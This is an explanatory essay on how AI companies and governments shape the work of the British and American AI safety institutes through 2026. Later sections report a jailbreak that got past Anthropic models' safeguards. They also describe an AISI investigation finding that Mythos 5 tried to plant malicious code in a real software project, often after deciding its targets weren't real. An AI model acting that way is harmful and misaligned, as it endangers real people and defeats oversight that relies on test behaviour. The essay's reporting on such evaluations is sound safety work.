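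Companies can also negotiate the terms of testing agreements, exchange staff with an institute, help pay for research, or join its working groups. But governments have their own plans for the institutes, and in 2026 the White House intervened in their work more openly than any company has.

### Testing by consent

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Britain launched its safety institute at the summit, and the United States announced one the same week.

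By February 2024 the companies and the British institute, AISI, disagreed about what the companies had agreed to. China Daily relayed a Financial Times report in which people close to the companies stressed that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of AISI's tests. The companies had also urged AISI to work faster. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that they had agreed to testing before release and that AISI was now doing it. Both sides had a point, because the companies had agreed to let officials test their models but had not promised to wait for the results. Asking testers to hurry can also change what they test, since some dangers take much longer to study than others.

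Some companies preferred to deal with American testers. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico that spring that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute and that companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but "very difficult to implement".

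It is unclear how much access AISI had at that stage. AISI reported in 2024 that it had tested one advanced model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. A committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models in advance. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written parliamentary answer that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests. The government has a decent reason for this, since a list of models under test would reveal unreleased products. But the policy also lets a company refuse to share a model without the public finding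 out.

AISI tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", and that a promised law would make it easier to work with more companies. Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

### What the agreements promise

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

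The American and British institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and published the results in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Customers therefore had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the findings, although Anthropic could have acted on them earlier.

Britain signed broader memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. They covered work with AISI and the use of AI in public services, science or the wider economy. Google DeepMind also agreed to study with AISI how to monitor a model's reasoning and how models affect people's wellbeing. A company that helps choose joint research topics has a direct say in part of an institute's agenda. The two topics don't look especially convenient for Google DeepMind, which sells a chatbot that could affect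 its users' wellbeing.

The British memoranda may create a conflict of interest inside the government. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister negotiating over a new data centre might prefer that testers in the same department not embarrass the investor during the talks. There is no public evidence that a minister has asked AISI to hold back a report for this reason, and its 2026 reports on Anthropic suggest that it has some freedom.

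### Staff, money and the consortium

AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October. He still argues that democratic institutions should check the companies' work, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

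An institute that refused to hire from AI companies would have trouble finding people who know how to test the most advanced models. But people hired from these companies may also bring their former employers' sense of which dangers matter. AISI mainly studies dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which closely resemble those in the companies' own safety frameworks. The resemblance could come from shared training and friendships, without any lobbying, or both groups could be right about the dangers.

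In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, as the US institute was by then called. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had spent months fighting the administration. A Commerce Department official put it more mildly, thanking Burns and saying the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

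In removing Burns, the White House was objecting to a company it disliked, and it doesn't seem to have been protecting CAISI's independence from industry. Someone from a friendlier company might have kept the job. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

Companies also share some research costs with AISI. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and Amazon offered computing power. The fund may influence which problems university researchers work on, but it has little direct effect on which models AISI tests. AISI also has access to publicly funded supercomputers, so it doesn't need a company's computers for most of its own experiments.

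CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't want a weak tester, but a well-funded federal institute would also strengthen its argument that companies should deal with Washington instead of fifty states. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, made a similar request, quoted in CIO Dive's report on industry's reaction to the renaming of CAISI in 2025.

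The US institute also started a consortium in February 2024, with more than 200 members. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined, as did universities and civil society groups. Members signed research agreements and joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and labeling AI-generated content. Companies with engineers to spare could probably contribute more to these groups than small charities could.

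The government could change the consortium's work too. Wired reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement for members dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The new wording was the Trump administration's language, and at least one company, Anthropic, was asking the government that month to preserve the institute's safety work.

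### New names and narrower remits

Britain renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The US institute became CAISI that June.

| Institute | Earlier remit | Remit after the 2025 renaming |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Extreme risks such as weapons and loss of control, along with harms to society such as bias and misinformation | Serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; no work on bias or freedom of speech |
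| United States | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; security flaws in foreign models; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation |

Both institutes kept their work on security risks but lost most of their work on discrimination. In Britain, this went against Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would examine bias and misinformation. Companies may have been pleased, since Google and Microsoft had just asked for the EU's Code to make addressing discrimination optional. But no company is known to have asked Britain for the change, and ministers had their own reason to make it, since they wanted good relations with Washington. Trump had just returned to office, and his vice president had attacked European regulation in Paris that week.

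The British government announced its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name. Anthropic had complained that the Paris summit paid too little attention to AI's risks, and it had less reason than most companies to want the word "safety" removed, so the timing is not strong evidence of a bargain.

The American case is better documented. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that an early draft of the announcement kept the word "safety" and most of the institute's responsibilities. Within days the administration chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit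 innovators. It also assigned CAISI to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

One sentence in the statement says CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, which closely resembles OpenAI's request in March for a "front door" to the federal government. Agreements with companies would stay voluntary, which OpenAI had also wanted. The request came first and was fairly specific, so OpenAI may well have influenced this part of the remit. But the institute had been arranging tests with companies since 2024, and an administration that wanted to help industry could have thought of a single contact point without OpenAI's letter.

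The rest of the statement is harder to trace to a company. The complaint about censorship comes from conservative politics. The public record shows companies influencing mostly how they would deal with CAISI, while the administration decided which subjects to drop.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it thought too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. The White House then began planning a federal review of advanced models. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI early, and under one plan technology executives and officials would have designed the review together, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on the planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms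 on plans for model review* (2026).

Trump cancelled a signing event in May, saying the order might become a "blocker" to innovation. Several chief executives invited at the last minute couldn't attend but still supported the order, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). Their support seems to conflict with the claim that industry's objections helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30, but both could be true, since a chief executive can support an order in general while the company's policy team tries to soften it.

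Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains. The order therefore moved decisions about testing from a scientific agency toward the intelligence services. It could also delay foreign testers' access to new models if the US government counts AISI among the "other partners".

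Officials soon told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that CAISI's research helps companies that build models and benchmarks. A critic of AI companies and a politician who wants American companies to succeed would probably both want CAISI to keep publishing.

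### How Anthropic's models went offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed a voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The controls applied to foreign users, but a company that can't check every customer's nationality may have to shut down the whole service.

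The government acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company restored the models on 1 July with new software that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also offered the American government wider early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government thus got more access by using a legal power than it had by asking.

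Amazon also seems to have had a part in this. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The company is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells its own AI models. It may have found a real danger and reported it responsibly, seen an advantage in the government examining a competitor, or both. A company that reports a flaw in another company's model can change what officials investigate much faster than a consultation response could.

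Personal relations also mattered. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes how Anthropic irritated the White House by publicly dismissing Amazon's report and enlisting a security expert whom officials considered a partisan Democrat. A White House official said the government's "hands were tied". Anthropic was spending record amounts on well-connected lobbyists, yet it couldn't prevent the most damaging decision the government had made about an AI company.

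Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear can't fully explain its cooperation. But Semafor had reason to call the new reviews "nominally voluntary", because every company had just seen what the Commerce Department could do.

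### A framework the public cannot read

Trump administration officials met technology leaders on 4 August to finalise the process for reviewing AI models before release. The process covers only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Open models, such as those Meta and Nvidia are developing, are exempt. This is difficult to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so testing it beforehand is the last chance to catch a problem. The exemption would help Meta and Nvidia, but it also fits the administration's existing support for open models. Because the negotiations are secret, it is unclear whether the companies influenced the exemption.

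The White House had not released its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power, had requested the framework in August and then sued. The two sides narrowed the request in September. On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing.

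The US government found 30 records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep secret and internal deliberations. Parts of a document about testing for cyberweapons may well deserve to be secret, but it is less obvious why the public can't know which companies take part or what legal authority the government relies on. Protect Democracy had also asked about both.

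Without the framework and its earlier drafts, researchers can't use any of the usual methods for measuring influence. They can't count how many of a company's requests officials accepted or compare the company's wording with the final text.

The administration has since renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics worry that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. In November the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research.

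### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. No company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not link the decision to AISI's awkward findings about Mythos 5.

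Later that month another explanation appeared. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. According to Kelly, a senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy may also explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. At about the same time, however, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits the policy only if American officials had seen that model first.

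The British government did not criticise Anthropic, and a spokesperson pointed out to ITPro that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. So a company has refused access without any visible penalty, at least in Britain. Officials may have kept quiet because they knew about Washington's request, or because a public complaint might have lost them access to the next model.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, he had reportedly lobbied the Americans himself, and he credited a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

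Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, responded to the September refusal by calling for compulsory testing, writing on X that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Parliament could make a test by AISI a condition of selling an advanced model in Britain, so a company that refused would lose customers. But if the American government forbade a company to share its model, the company would have to leave the British market or disobey Washington. Most would probably leave, because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States.

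Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was more pessimistic. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. This may underestimate what AISI has to offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so the companies and the American government would also lose something if it couldn't test the companies' models.

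### Findings the companies did not choose

AISI has published a good deal of bad news about the companies that supply its models, which a dependent institute would be expected to avoid. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan announced that access would continue, AISI released a detailed study of the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

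In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test in a simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, but it was particularly common in Mythos 5. They advised testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

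The study is strong evidence of AISI's independence. Anthropic is unlikely to have suggested it, because it gives customers unwelcome information about a product and takes away a convenient excuse. AISI was also publishing something uncomfortable about its own work, since the incident happened in its tests, with safeguards it had switched off.

It is less clear who set the agenda for AISI's April evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos preview. The preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web. The simulation was AISI's own, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen the test.

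But a frightening test result can be good publicity. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and the findings supported Anthropic's account of how powerful it was. Security experts cited them widely, according to The Star. A company has much more reason to dislike a report that its model behaves badly than one that its model is dangerously capable.

Companies may still influence when such reports appear. Testers often see confidential details and unfixed security flaws, and it is reasonable to give a company time to repair a flaw before criminals read about it. A company could also use this allowance to delay embarrassing results until after a launch. The full terms of the testing arrangements would show whether a company can ask for changes or a delay, and how long a delay can last.

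The most critical work published by the US institute, CAISI, has been about Chinese companies. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack. This work was easier to publish because DeepSeek had released its models' weights publicly, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them and had no future access to lose. It also suited the administration, which had told CAISI to look for flaws in adversaries' AI. When CAISI stopped reporting on AI models in 2026, the known order to stop came from the White House, while OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more support.
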